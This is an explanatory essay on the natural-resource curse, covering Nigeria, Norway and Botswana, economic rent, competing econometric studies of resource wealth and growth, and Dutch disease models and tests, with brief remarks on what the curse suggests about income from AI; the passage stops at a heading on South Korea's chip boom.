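# The resource curse: why countries rich in natural resources often fare badly, and what that suggests about income from AI

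## What the resource curse is

The resource curse is the claim that natural-resource wealth tends to leave a country with slower growth, worse government or more conflict than it would otherwise have. Most of the research concerns oil, gas and minerals. Countries with similar resources have fared very differently.

*Natural Resources*, a survey of the field by van der Ploeg (2011), calls Nigeria perhaps the most dramatic example of the resource curse. Oil brought the country about $33 per inhabitant in 1965 and $325 in 2000. Over the same period, income per head, adjusted for local prices, stayed near $1,100, leaving Nigeria among the fifteen poorest countries. (The oil and income figures are in different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other.) *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse* (Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian, 2003), on which the survey draws, puts Nigeria's total oil revenue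 over those 35 years at about $350 billion in 1995 prices, excluding the foreign oil companies' share.

Poverty spread in Nigeria as oil money came in. In 1970 about 36% of Nigerians, some 19 million people, lived on less than a dollar a day. By 2000 the share had risen to just under 70%, or 90 million people. (Van der Ploeg gives 26% for 1970, which looks like a slip.) The richest 2% of Nigerians earned as much as the poorest 17% in 1970, and as much as the poorest 55% in 2000.

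Nigeria's stock of buildings and machines grew by 6.7% a year after independence, but total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 1.2% a year. Factories ran at about a third of capacity, and the government owned much of the idle plant. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian blame waste and corruption. Nigeria's history alone cannot show whether oil was the cause, though, because nobody can observe how the country would have done without it, and by their own figures Nigeria grew faster after 1960 than oil producers in general.

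Norway, which also exports oil, has a GDP of about $90,000 per person and a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) worth $2.2 trillion, according to The Economist (2026). Botswana got 40% of its GDP from diamonds when van der Ploeg wrote. He reports that its economy had grown faster than any other since 1965 and that its income per head was at least ten times Nigeria's.

Economists once had good reason to expect natural resources to help countries grow. According to Stevens (2015) in *The Resource Curse Revisited*, development theorists in the 1950s and 1960s believed poor countries stayed poor because they lacked savings to invest and foreign currency to buy machinery. Oil exports provide both. Coal and iron ore had also supplied the steel industries of Britain, Germany and the United States when such heavy materials cost too much to ship across the world. Sachs and Warner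 (1997), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, accept all this but ask why resource-poor Korea and Japan, which import their iron ore, became world-class steel producers while oil-rich Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela went bankrupt.

Writers differ over how much the word "curse" covers. Frankel (2012) uses a mild version, in which resource-rich countries have on average failed to do better than others. Sachs and Warner make a stronger claim, that such countries grow more slowly. *The ‘Resource Curse’*, an analysis from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, adds corruption, ineffective government and political violence to the harms.

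A country can also grow more slowly than another and still have a higher income. Sachs and Warner imagine two identical economies, one of which strikes oil. Its income jumps at once. If its growth then slows, the oil country can still be richer for many years before the other economy catches up and perhaps overtakes it.

### Rent

A barrel from an easy oilfield sells for the same price as a similar barrel from a difficult one, so the owner of the easy field earns much more than the oil cost to produce. Economists call this excess "rent", meaning income above what is needed to bring a good to market.

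*The New Resource Curse* (2026) puts oil at $106 a barrel in late April 2026, after Israel and the United States went to war with Iran, up from $64 a year earlier. Suppose that a field's full cost is $24 a barrel, including wages, pipes, shipping and a normal return, which is just enough profit to persuade a company to drill there instead of investing elsewhere. The rent is then $40 a barrel when oil sells for $64, and $82 when it sells for $106. The price rose by about two thirds and the rent roughly doubled, with no change in how the field operated.

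Who keeps the $40 depends on law and bargaining. If the state takes three quarters through royalties and taxes, it gets $30 and the company gets $10. A state that owns the oil company outright can keep the full $40. An official who sells a drilling licence too cheaply in return for a bribe transfers some of the public's rent to the company and some to himself.

Rent is tempting to tax because the company would still pump the oil if the state took $39 of the $40. More generally, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) state in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that taxing rent does not reduce efficiency, whereas taxing the normal return discourages investment. They add that rent is hard to measure. A company that drilled nine dry holes before it found oil may appear to earn a huge rent on the tenth, but part of that income is its reward for taking the risk.

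### Prices, institutions and two meanings of "rich in oil"

Traded goods, such as cars and wheat, can be sold across borders. Non-traded goods, such as haircuts, building work and restaurant meals, are used where they are made. The real exchange rate is the price of a country's non-traded goods relative to its traded goods. Suppose a haircut and a shirt each cost $10. Oil money arrives, people spend more, and the price of a haircut rises to $15. The shirt stays at $10, because shops can import one at the world price. The real exchange rate has risen by half, and the local shirtmaker now has to compete for staff with better-paid barbers while still selling his shirts for $10.

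Institutions are the rules and bodies that determine who may own, tax, spend and govern, such as courts, the civil service and elections. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, quotes the economist Douglass North's shorter definition, "the rules of the game in a society". For their statistical analysis, Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian measure institutions with a composite score for how well a country protects property and upholds the law.

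Institutions and resources can affect each other. Honest courts may prevent the theft of oil money, but resource wealth may also shape the courts. Frankel, in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, argues that resources shaped institutions in colonial America. Spain's colonies had gold and sugar and developed oligarchies that lived off them. England's colonies in North America had almost no gold, and their governments had little choice but to foster private business.

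"Rich in oil" can mean resource abundance, which is how much resource wealth a country has, usually per person. It can also mean resource dependence, which is the share of a country's exports, output or public revenue that comes from resources. Two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, show how much these can differ.

| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million |
| Oil output per year | $20 billion | $20 billion |
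| All other output per year | $380 billion | $20 billion |
| Oil output per person (abundance) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Oil as a share of all output (dependence) | 5% | 50% |

The two produce the same amount of oil, but Belmar is ten times as dependent on it because it makes so little else. Now suppose that half of Belmar's other businesses close for reasons unrelated to oil. Its other output falls to $10 billion and its dependence rises to 67%, though it produces no more oil than before. A researcher who compared dependence with income across many such countries would find that the more dependent ones tend to be poorer, and might conclude that oil causes poverty, when in Belmar the poverty caused the dependence.

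Some of the literature confuses abundance with dependence. Sachs and Warner put "abundance" in their title but measured resource exports as a share of GDP, which is dependence. Van der Ploeg reports World Bank estimates for nearly 120 countries in 2000, in which richer countries tended to have more natural wealth per person than poor ones but depended on it less, since it made up a smaller share of their total wealth. Some researchers have therefore turned to natural experiments, which use a chance event, such as where drillers happened to find oil, to separate cause from correlation.

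### History of the idea

People were suspicious of easy wealth long before economics existed. Stevens starts with the fourteenth-century Arab philosopher Ibn Khaldun, who described a stage of waste and squandering in the life of a state. In 1576 the French philosopher Jean Bodin argued that fertile soil made people soft and cowardly, while a barren country made them "careful, vigilant, and industrious".

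The modern argument began in 1950, when the economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer argued separately that raw materials would lose value over the long run against manufactured goods. A copper exporter would have to ship more copper each decade to buy the same machine. Many concluded that poor countries should build up industry behind tariffs. Sachs and Warner call this advice a great historical mistake because that kind of industry failed almost everywhere. Other economists of the 1950s and 1960s worried that mines and plantations bought little from local firms and sold little to them, so their growth did not spread to the rest of the economy.

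Then oil prices soared in the 1970s, and oil exporters ran into trouble anyway. Low prices for raw materials could not explain this, so economists began to ask how a large inflow of money affects a country. In March 1975, Stevens, writing under a pseudonym in a Beirut trade journal, used the phrase "the curse of oil" and predicted that oil would do to the Arab world what the Mongol hordes had done in the thirteenth century. Economists also studied the Netherlands, where manufacturing declined after the discovery of a large gas field.

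Alan Gelb's 1988 study of oil exporters stressed that governments had collected most of the rent, so their decisions were what needed explaining. Richard Auty brought the term "resource curse" into the formal economics literature in 1993. A year later he wrote that the curse was "not an iron law" but a strong recurrent tendency. In 1995 Sachs and Warner published the first version of their worldwide comparison of growth rates, and much of the later statistical work builds on it or disputes it.

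### The rival explanations

Sachs and Warner point out that if a government merely wasted its oil money, the country would be poorer than it might have been, but this would not explain why it grew more slowly than a country with no oil. Any explanation of the resource curse therefore has to identify something else that oil damages, and the main explanations differ over what that is.

- Dutch disease is the shrinking of a country's other exporting industries when one exporting sector booms and the real exchange rate rises.
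- Resources may help a country that already has industry, by giving its factories cheap fuel and ore, and keep a country without industry from ever building any.
- Oil and mineral prices swing widely, so governments that borrow and spend in the good years have to cut back in the bad ones, often with nothing saved to replace what they have dug up.
- Where institutions are weak, a large rent draws people into rent-seeking, which means spending effort to capture existing income instead of producing more.
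- A rentier state, one that lives mainly on rents, often from abroad, and not on taxes from its own people, has less reason to answer to them.
- Armed groups may fight over an oilfield or a mine, or use its income to pay for a war they were already fighting.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same country. In Nigeria, factory use collapsed, military rulers plundered the oil money, and growth was much less steady than in other oil producers. Some economists doubt that there is much to explain. Stevens notes that the statistical results depend heavily on which years a study covers, and Real Instituto Elcano finds the Dutch disease, rent-seeking and rentier-state explanations weak in both theory and evidence.

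### Why writers on AI cite it

An oilfield earns a lot of money with few workers, and AI may come to do the same on a larger scale. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that as income shifts from workers to the owners of machines, the most a government can raise by taxing wages falls towards zero as a share of output. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) compares AI with oil, arguing that a state funded by AI profits would have less need to develop its citizens' skills, and that rentier states already show how democracy can suffer. This worry is now called the intelligence curse.

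Some comparisons of AI income with oil income exaggerate how badly people in oil states fare. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the tokens, or pieces of text, that AI models process, says that most citizens of the oil states Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Van der Ploeg writes that the United Arab Emirates, another Gulf oil exporter, made major gains in literacy and life expectancy through free schooling and health care.

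## Whether resource-rich countries really grow more slowly

Most of the evidence for slower growth goes back to one comparison of countries, which Sachs and Warner first published in 1995 and extended two years later. They compared the growth of each country's output per person of working age between 1970 and 1990 with its exports of fuels, minerals and farm goods as a share of its 1970 output. A country could therefore count as resource-rich because it exported a lot of coffee. The average share was 16%.

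They then ran a regression, which finds the formula that best fits all the countries at once. The simplest version was:

growth per year = a + b × (log of 1970 income) + c × (primary exports ÷ GDP)

Income belongs in the formula because poor countries tend to grow faster than rich ones, other things being equal. Sachs and Warner estimated c at −9.43, with a t-statistic of −4.75. (The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and economists usually treat a value beyond 2 in either direction as unlikely to be chance.) The standard deviation of the export share, the typical distance from the average, was also 16 percentage points, and 0.16 × 9.43 is 1.51. So a country with a share of 32% instead of 16% would grow 1.51 percentage points a year more slowly, and after twenty years its income would be about a quarter lower than otherwise. The smallest effect they estimated later,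 −3.89, comes from a regression on a single decade. It implies growth 0.62 points a year slower, and income about 12% lower after twenty years.

Resource exporters might share some other handicap, so Sachs and Warner controlled for trade policy, investment, the rule of law and the change in export prices relative to import prices. The estimate did not shrink, coming to −10.26. Oil alone did not produce it either, since leaving out the eleven oil exporters in that sample gave −9.59. Manufacturing and services, taken by themselves, also grew more slowly in the resource exporters.

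Sachs and Warner dropped Chad, Gabon, Guyana and Malaysia because each lay far from the fitted line and strongly influenced it. This is a common precaution, but Malaysia was also a rare exception to the pattern they found. Of the 23 developing countries they counted in the top quarter for resource exports (their conclusion says 18), only Malaysia and Mauritius sustained growth of 2% a year per person.

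Sachs and Warner left several oil states out of their sample because GDP figures for 1970 or 1990 were missing. They list eight in one place (Bahrain, Iraq, Libya, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) and refer to seven in another. They expected that including these countries would strengthen the result, because even the fastest-growing, Oman, grew only 0.69% a year.

### Dividing by GDP

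A small GDP can make resources look like a cause of poverty, as in the invented country of Belmar, whose dependence on oil rose when half its other businesses closed. It can also make them look like a cause of slow growth. Two more invented countries, Fenland and Garrow, were identical in 1930 except that something was holding back Garrow's non-resource businesses.

| | Fenland | Garrow |
|---|---|---|
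| Resource exports per person, every year | $200 | $200 |
| Other output per person, 1930 | $800 | $800 |
| Yearly growth of other output | 3% | 1% |
| Other output per person, 1970 | $2,610 | $1,191 |
| Resource exports as a share of GDP, 1970 | 7% | 14% |
| Yearly growth of GDP per person, 1970–1990 | 2.8% | 0.9% |

Resources had the same effect on both countries. But a researcher whose data start in 1970 sees that the country with twice the resource share then grew two percentage points a year more slowly. The real cause of the slower growth might be malaria, bad government or a long road to the nearest port.

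Holding 1970 income constant, as Sachs and Warner did, does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a third country has the same income as Fenland, $2,810 per person, but gets $1,600 of it from oil. The rest of its economy is about as small as Garrow's, and if it has Garrow's handicap, it will grow as Garrow does. Because its income matches Fenland's, the regression compares the two and attributes its slower growth to oil.

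Sachs and Warner (2001), in *The curse of natural resources*, described this possible bias, with geography as the hidden handicap, and tried two ways of ruling it out. A lasting handicap should already have slowed a country in the 1960s, so they added growth in that decade to the regression. The resource coefficient stayed large, at −9.9. But growth in the 1960s had almost no bearing on later growth once the other variables were included (its t-statistic was 0.2), so it was a poor stand-in for a lasting handicap. They also added distance from the sea and from a major port, tropical land and malaria. The estimated loss for each extra percentage point of resource share then fell from about 0.05 to 0.03 points of growth a year, but was still statistically significant.

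They rejected the simplest fix, dividing resources by population. They argued that if resources do harm by crowding out other activity, what matters is their share of the economy. Canada has more natural resources per person than Zambia, but resources made up less than a tenth of Canada's economy and more than half of Zambia's. This is a fair reason to care about dependence, but it does not show that dependence came from having resources.

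### Abundance in place of dependence

In *The resource curse revisited and revised* (2008), Brunnschweiler and Bulte analysed resource abundance and dependence together. They treated dependence as an outcome, and found that a country's constitution, institutions and resource wealth all affected it. Once they did so, dependence had no effect on growth, and abundance raised it. In an earlier version they concluded that the resource curse "is a red herring", but they changed "is" to "may be" in the published article. *The resource curse hype*, an article in the magazine The Broker, makes the same argument, that countries with bad institutions attract little investment, so they grow slowly and go on depending on commodities.

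Brunnschweiler and Bulte used instrumental variables, which affect the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through it. They predicted each country's resource exports from its openness to trade in the 1950s and whether it had a presidential system, then used the predicted exports in place of the real ones. They measured abundance with the World Bank's estimates of the value of each country's oil, gas and minerals in the ground.

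Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, found a good deal wrong with this measure of abundance. The World Bank often had no data on reserves, and in those cases it assumed that every mine or field would last another 20 years, with rents growing at 3% a year and a discount rate of 4%. Where data do exist, the typical country's hard coal would last 122 years and its gold 16. The Bank's assumptions make the wealth in the ground 18.3 times the current year's rent for every mineral, so the measure was partly a measure of current resource income, which can itself depend on how well the economy is doing.

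Brunnschweiler and Bulte also mistakenly used GDP figures that were not adjusted for inflation, so average growth from 1970 to 2000 came out at 5.8% a year instead of 1.5%. Openness and a presidential system predicted resource exports too weakly to be good instruments.

Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke reran the analysis with corrected GDP and a different instrument, an estimate of the minerals in the ground in 1970, including deposits discovered later. They chose it because what lies under a country is close to a matter of luck. Resource dependence still had no significant effect on growth, but neither did the value of resources in the ground. They therefore found no support for the growth benefit that Brunnschweiler and Bulte had reported, and no evidence that resources slow growth as Sachs and Warner had claimed, at least not directly.

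### How rich, or how fast

Growth between 1970 and 1990 is an odd test of oil's effect on countries that struck it long before. Venezuela began commercial production in 1917, Iraq in 1923 and Kuwait in 1938. By 1960 Kuwait's GDP per person was $28,813 in 1990 dollars, against $11,328 in the United States, according to Alexeev (2012), in *The Oil Curse*. He contrasts these figures with Sachs and Warner's remark that there is "virtually no overlap" between resource-rich countries and those with high GDP. Their sample left out oil states that were among the richest countries in the world.

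A mature oil producer can also grow slowly even when nothing is wrong in the rest of its economy. If half of its output is oil, and it pumps the same amount every year while the other half of the economy grows by 3%, its GDP grows by only 1.5%. Some economists call this "resource drag". It cannot fully explain Sachs and Warner's result, though, because they found slower growth in manufacturing and services too.

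Alexeev and Conrad (2009), in *The Elusive Curse of Oil*, compared how rich countries were in 2000, because income levels reflect all past growth, including growth before 1970. Across 118 countries, those with more oil were richer, after controlling for latitude, region and the share of people of European descent. Doubling oil output per person was associated with about 7% more income. Oil's share of GDP also had a positive coefficient, even though dividing by GDP biases that measure towards finding harm.

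Alexeev and Conrad's result is weaker than it may sound, because GDP includes the oil. If oil added to GDP without affecting the rest of the economy, each extra percentage point in oil's share of GDP would go with income a little over 1% higher. Their estimate is 1.5%, with a standard error of 0.7. That is consistent with oil neither helping nor harming the rest of the economy, and hard to reconcile with serious harm.

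Results from more recent data are similar. Brückner, Bou Habib and Lokanc (2023), in *Natural Resources, State Ownership, and Economic Development*, reproduced Sachs and Warner's estimate of −9.4 and Alexeev and Conrad's results, then extended both kinds of comparison to 2020. Countries with 1% more oil output per person had incomes about 0.11% higher in 2020, almost the same relationship as in 2000. They found no significant link between resources and growth over 1970–2020. They describe resources as supporting long-term growth, but their evidence for this comes from income levels. They also found less extreme poverty in resource-rich countries in 2000, in a sample of about 80 countries, but had poverty figures for only 12 or 13 countries in 2020.

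### Which twenty years

In *Open Questions about the Link Between Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, Maloney applied Sachs and Warner's formula to other periods and did not get the same result. Maloney attributed the original result to unmeasured differences between countries. A related finding did hold up, that countries grew more slowly when they earned their export income from only a few products. About half of that effect came from the more volatile real exchange rate and the lower trade in similar goods with other countries that accompanied it. This suggests that the problem is a narrow range of exports, whether a country sells oil or bananas.

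Kinnaman (2017), in *Lifting the Curse*, ran a version of the regression 25 times, once for each starting year from 1970 to 1994, always looking at the following twenty years. For 1970, with Sachs and Warner's countries, the result came close to theirs: about −9 in their units. The estimate then climbed. In that group of countries it was last significantly negative for 1986, and in a larger sample for 1979. For 1994, with 153 countries, it was significantly positive and about as large as the original penalty. (Among the 52 original countries with full data for 1994 it was positive but not significant.)

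Commodity prices are the most likely reason why the results differ. They fell sharply in the 1980s, in the second half of Sachs and Warner's period, and rose in the mid-2000s, in the middle of the period that starts in 1994. Kinnaman suggests this explanation but does not test it. It does not easily fit the 1970s, when prices soared and Sachs and Warner still found that resource exporters grew more slowly. Whatever the reason, a law of development should not change sign when the starting year moves by a couple of decades. If prices are the reason, the positive result for 1994 deserves as much caution as the negative one for 1970.

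### Before and after a discovery

Comparing a country with its own past avoids many of these difficulties, because its climate, location and colonial history stay the same. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Smith (2013) found sixteen countries that produced less than one barrel of oil and gas per person in 1950 and later passed ten barrels a year, among them Norway, Nigeria, Oman and Ecuador. He added Botswana for its diamonds. He compared the change in each country's income after production took off with the change in countries of the same region that had stayed resource-poor.

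Income per person rose by about 36% relative to the comparison countries, with the gain coming in roughly the first ten years. After that, the new producers grew at about the same pace as the others until year 30, with a slight dip at the end. Smith found a lasting rise in income but not in growth. The gain was confined to poorer countries. In the five members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, the effect was slightly negative and not significant, partly because oil was small relative to their existing output. *The resource curse exorcised* (2015), the published version, also reports a lasting gain.

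The design could overstate the benefits of oil, because it includes only countries that succeeded in pumping a lot and leaves out any that found oil but failed to develop it. Smith partly checked this by lowering the threshold to five barrels, which added Albania, Cameroon, Egypt, Hungary, Indonesia and Tunisia. The effect shrank slightly but remained significant. Removing Botswana also reduced the effect and left it only weakly significant.

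Cassidy (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used geology instead. Oil forms only in sedimentary basins, areas where layers of rock have built up over millions of years, and governments can't choose how much of their territory lies in such basins. He used basins as an instrument for oil production, and he too found that oil raises GDP per person.

Smith also estimated the effect country by country, using a method called synthetic control. For each new producer, he built a weighted blend of resource-poor countries in the same region whose income had moved most like the producer's before the oil, and used it to estimate how the country would have done without oil. Botswana, the Republic of Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Nigeria and Oman did significantly better than their blends. Algeria, New Zealand and Yemen did noticeably worse, though New Zealand had no good match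 because it was one of the richest countries in the world in 1950. The other OECD countries grew about as fast as their blends.

Nigeria is a surprise on the first list because it is known as the classic case of the curse. Its blend consists of other countries in sub-Saharan Africa, many of which also had dismal decades, so Nigeria could have done better than them and still wasted a great deal. GDP also counts the oil itself, even when little of the money reaches ordinary people. Oman is on the list too, although Sachs and Warner had cited its slow growth. Its blend is entirely Egypt, so the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two countries are alike.

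### Adding up the studies

Kinnaman also reviewed about twenty earlier papers. He concluded that few studies find slower growth, apart from Sachs and Warner's own and those that reuse their data. He counted only one of the papers, by Arezki and van der Ploeg in 2011, as finding a curse for resources in general. That count is too low, because his own summary includes a 2001 paper by Thorvaldur Gylfason that linked a larger share of natural resources in national wealth to slower growth.

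Alssadek and Benhin (2023), in *Natural resource curse*, list more than a dozen later papers, from 2010 onwards, and find no consensus. Two of these, both from 2019, cover resource-rich countries in sub-Saharan Africa. One uses data on 21 countries from 1970 to 2014 and finds that resource rents, measured as a share of GDP, reduce income. The other uses data on 22 countries from 1998 to 2016 and finds that rents, measured per person, increase it. The two papers use different methods, but they also differ in their measure of rents and the years they cover, the same choices that divided the earlier studies.

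The evidence for a general growth penalty is therefore poor. It is strongest for the years after 1970 and for measures that divide by GDP, and it weakens when researchers use other periods or measures. There is better evidence that oil makes countries richer on average, though much of the gain may be the oil money itself. Averages also hide how much the experiences of resource-rich countries differ. Van der Ploeg stresses that this variation is enormous, and Smith's country results support him.

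Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke offer one reason for the variety. They found no direct effect of resources on growth, but they estimate that exporting more oil and minerals makes growth more erratic, and that erratic growth is slower on average. By their estimates, a country whose resource exports are one standard deviation higher (7.5 percentage points of GDP) gains 0.43 percentage points of growth a year directly and loses 0.7 through instability. These figures are rough because the direct gain is not statistically significant and the 1970 minerals predict resource exports only weakly in this calculation.

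In that model, the harm outweighs the gain in any country whose growth typically strays from its expected path by more than 2.45 percentage points a year. Only 20 of the 68 countries studied had steadier growth than that, and most of them were rich. Bolivia and Norway both depended on oil, gas and minerals at a level of about 15% between 1970 and 2003, but only Norway's growth was steady enough for the gain to outweigh the harm. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke credit Norway's strong institutions and developed financial system. Other economists also think the quality of institutions explains which countries gain and which lose, although Smith found the largest gains in poorer countries, where institutions are usually weaker.

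## Dutch disease: how a resource boom shrinks other exporting industries

Dutch disease could hurt even a country with good courts, sound banks and steady prices. The Netherlands was rich and well governed in 1959, when drillers found Europe's largest gas field near Groningen. Gas exports brought in foreign currency, the guilder rose, and Dutch manufacturers found it harder to sell abroad. Unemployment rose from 1.1% in 1970 to 5.1% in 1977. That November, The Economist called the problem "the Dutch disease".

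Gas was only partly responsible for the Netherlands' economic trouble in the 1970s. Oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, and much of western Europe went into recession, with or without gas of its own. The Dutch government had also raised welfare spending, relying on its gas income. W. Max Corden, an Australian economist who did much to explain Dutch disease, wrote in a 1984 survey that the real Dutch problem was this spending, which politicians later found hard to cut, rather than the squeeze on manufacturing.

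### Corden and Neary's model

Corden and Neary (1982), in *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy*, set out the standard theory. They model a country with energy, manufacturing and services sectors. Energy and manufactures are traded internationally at prices the country is too small to affect. Services are not traded, so their price adjusts until domestic demand equals domestic supply.

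Then the energy sector booms, and the same workers and equipment produce more. Corden and Neary treat this as a free, one-off improvement in technology, which affects the sector just as a rise in the world price of energy would. They acknowledge that a gas discovery is somewhat different because it usually follows years of costly exploration.

In the simplest version of the model, equipment can be used only in its own sector, but workers can move freely between sectors. They go wherever pay is highest, so all three sectors end up paying the same wage.

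When a gas company earns more from each worker, it offers higher pay to attract more of them, and people leave factories and shops to work there. Corden and Neary call this the resource movement effect. The effect is small when the booming sector employs few people, and they thought it negligible for Britain's North Sea oil.

Gas also makes the country richer, and people spend part of the extra income on services. This spending effect raises the price of services, so restaurants can pay more and hire people away from the factories, which have to match the higher wage while still selling at world prices.

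| | Resource movement effect | Spending effect |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing output | falls | falls |
| Services output | falls | rises |
| Price of services (real exchange rate) | rises | rises |
| What a wage buys in manufactures | rises | rises |
| What a wage buys in services | rises | falls |

Both effects therefore shrink manufacturing. Services may grow or shrink, depending on which effect is stronger. Workers can buy more manufactured goods, but if the spending effect dominates, a worker who spends most of his pay on rent and meals may be worse off. Factory owners lose because their costs have risen while their prices have stayed the same. The country makes fewer manufactured goods and buys more of them, so it imports the difference.

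The boom must still raise potential national welfare if, as Corden and Neary assume, wages adjust freely and everyone who wants a job has one. The factories close because the country can now pay for manufactured goods more easily by exporting the resource.

### When equipment can move too

Over a longer period, firms can also move capital, meaning machines and buildings, between sectors, which makes the effect on manufacturing less certain. Suppose that a factory job needs three machines and a service job needs one. A country with 100 workers and 200 machines uses them all when 50 people work in each sector. Now the gas company hires ten workers and no machines. If five of them came from each sector, the remaining 90 workers would use only 180 machines, and 20 would stand idle. Using all 200 machines at the old prices requires 55 people in factories and 35 in services, so manufacturing employment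 grows by five.

A resource boom can also expand manufacturing, which Corden and Neary call "pro-industrialisation". This happens only when manufacturing uses more capital per worker than services do, and the spending effect still works against it. If capital can move into the energy sector as well, the outcome depends on how the three sectors rank in capital per worker. Manufacturing is certain to shrink in only two of the six possible rankings.

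These complications matter less for most oil and gas producers. They arise from the resource movement effect, which is small when an industry needs few local workers, so most of the pressure on factories comes from spending.

### A country of 100 workers

An imaginary country of 100 workers can illustrate the spending effect. Each worker makes one unit of either manufactures or services a year. Every unit sells for 1, so each worker earns 1 and the country earns 100. People spend half their income on manufactures and half on services, so 50 work in factories and 50 in services.

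The country then finds gas that yields a rent of 20 a year and needs no workers. Its income is now 120, and people want 60 units of each good. Services have to be produced at home, so 60 people work in services, which leaves 40 in the factories. The country makes 40 units of manufactures and buys the other 20 abroad with its gas income. Manufacturing has shrunk by a fifth, and people consume 20% more of everything.

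(In this example the price of services ends up where it began, because a worker makes one unit in either job however many others do the same. In Corden and Neary's version, each extra barber in a crowded shop adds less than the one before, so barbers' shops take on more staff only if the price of a haircut rises.)

If the gas runs out, ten people go back to the factories. In *The 'Dutch Disease': A Disease after All?* (1984), Sweder van Wijnbergen asked whether the country would then be back where it started or might have lost something in the meantime. Factories may get better at making goods through practice, which economists call learning-by-doing, so a country that makes fewer goods now may be worse at making them later.

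In Paul Krugman's model in *The Narrow Moving Band* (1987), a boom that lasts long enough lets foreign rivals build up a lead in some industries, and those industries do not come back when the boom ends. Kiminori Matsuyama showed in 1992 that even fertile land could slow growth in this way. He assumed that all the learning happens in factories, so a country that trades with the world and farms well learns less because more of its people stay on the land.

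Suppose, then, that each factory worker adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly growth of productivity, and that services improve at the same pace because good techniques spread. Productivity grows by 2.5% a year with 50 factory workers and 2.0% with 40. Suppose also that the gas rent grows in step with wages, so that the 40/60 split lasts. After t years, the income of the gas country relative to an identical country without gas is

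1.2 × e^(−0.005t)

This equals 1 when t = ln(1.2) ÷ 0.005, or about 36 years. (If growth compounds annually instead of continuously, it takes 37.) The gas country starts 20% richer, but it is poorer once the two incomes have crossed.

| Year | Income without gas | Gas rent grows with wages | Gas rent stays at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| 20 | 165 | 179 | 172 |
| 36 | 246 | 247 | 237 |
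| 50 | 349 | 326 | 319 |
| 100 | 1,218 | 887 | 1,015 |

In the last column the rent stays at 20 while everything else grows, so it matters less each year. Workers drift back to the factories, where about 47 of them work by year 50, and growth recovers towards 2.5%. But the country without gas overtakes the gas country after only 28 years, and because of the lost years of learning, the gas country's income eventually settles a fifth below its neighbour's.

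Even so, the gas may be worth having. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the income streams in the second and third columns have the same value today, and at any higher rate the stream with gas is worth more. A government could avoid much of the squeeze by saving the rent abroad, as Norway does through its fund, so that people at home don't spend it all on services.

The whole loss depends on the assumption that factory workers learn things on the job that benefit the wider economy and service workers do not. If a software consultant or a builder learns as much on the job as a machinist, growth stays the same when ten people change jobs, and the gas country stays ahead permanently.

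### Tests of the theory

Prices and exports behave much as the theory predicts. Harding, Stefanski and Toews (2020), in *Boom Goes the Price*, studied discoveries of giant oil and gas fields, whose timing is largely luck, and found that a discovery worth 10% of a country's GDP raised its real exchange rate by 1.5% within ten years. If the effect grows in proportion, a discovery worth a year's GDP would raise it by about 15%.

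The rise began before any oil flowed, and it came from higher prices for non-traded goods. Workers also moved from traded to non-traded industries. This is good evidence for the spending effect, because people can spend more as soon as they expect oil money.

Harding and Venables (2016), in *The Implications of Natural Resource Exports for Nonresource Trade*, estimated that when a country earns an extra dollar from resources, its other exports fall by 74 cents and its imports rise by 23 cents. Together these account for 97 cents, so countries on average save almost none of the money abroad. Manufactured exports fall more than others, especially in industries that can easily relocate.

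That effect is large, but it is not by itself a sign of harm. The imaginary country of 100 workers also made fewer manufactured goods after it found gas, yet it consumed more of everything.

Manufacturing output falls as well. In *The Structural Manifestation of the 'Dutch Disease'* (2010), Kareem Ismail of the International Monetary Fund used data on individual manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2004 and found that a 10% oil windfall went with an average fall of 3.4% in value added, a measure of output equal to sales minus the cost of materials and other bought-in inputs. The fall was smaller in industries that use a lot of capital, which fits Corden and Neary's reasoning that such industries suffer less when wages rise. It was also smaller in countries that restrict foreign investment.

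Allcott and Keniston (2018), in *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?*, compared American counties that had a lot of oil and gas with counties that had little, using census records of individual factories. Wages rose in the oil counties during booms, as the theory predicts, but manufacturing as a whole grew, because some factories supplied the drillers and others sold to neighbours who had become richer. Factories that sold to distant markets did contract, but their productivity was unaffected, so Allcott and Keniston found no sign of lost learning. From 1969 to 2014, a county with one standard deviation more oil and gas had real wages about 1% higher.

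American counties are a weak test of van Wijnbergen's worry, because workers can move in from the next state during a boom, which holds wages down, and a factory in Oklahoma can copy a technique from Ohio. A country that loses its factories may find it harder to regain the knowledge.

Studies of whole countries don't confirm that worry either. Magud and Sosa (2010), in *When and Why Worry About Real Exchange Rate Appreciation?*, reviewed the literature on Dutch disease. They concluded that inflows of foreign money do raise the real exchange rate and reduce manufacturing, but found no evidence that this slows a country's overall growth. (An overvalued or unstable real exchange rate did go with slower growth.)

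Kuralbayeva and Stefanski (2013), in *Windfalls, Structural Transformation and Specialization*, found that manufacturing in resource-rich places tends to be small but unusually productive. They attribute this to the least suited workers leaving the factories. This could hide some lost learning, since a factory's average productivity rises when it keeps only its best workers, even if its methods have stopped improving.

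Dutch disease therefore seems to change what a country produces, but it is doubtful that it slows growth. This fits the broader evidence, which does not show that having resources reliably slows growth. The concern is strongest for a country that quickly spends the income from a short boom and loses industries that would take decades to rebuild.

### South Korea's chip boom

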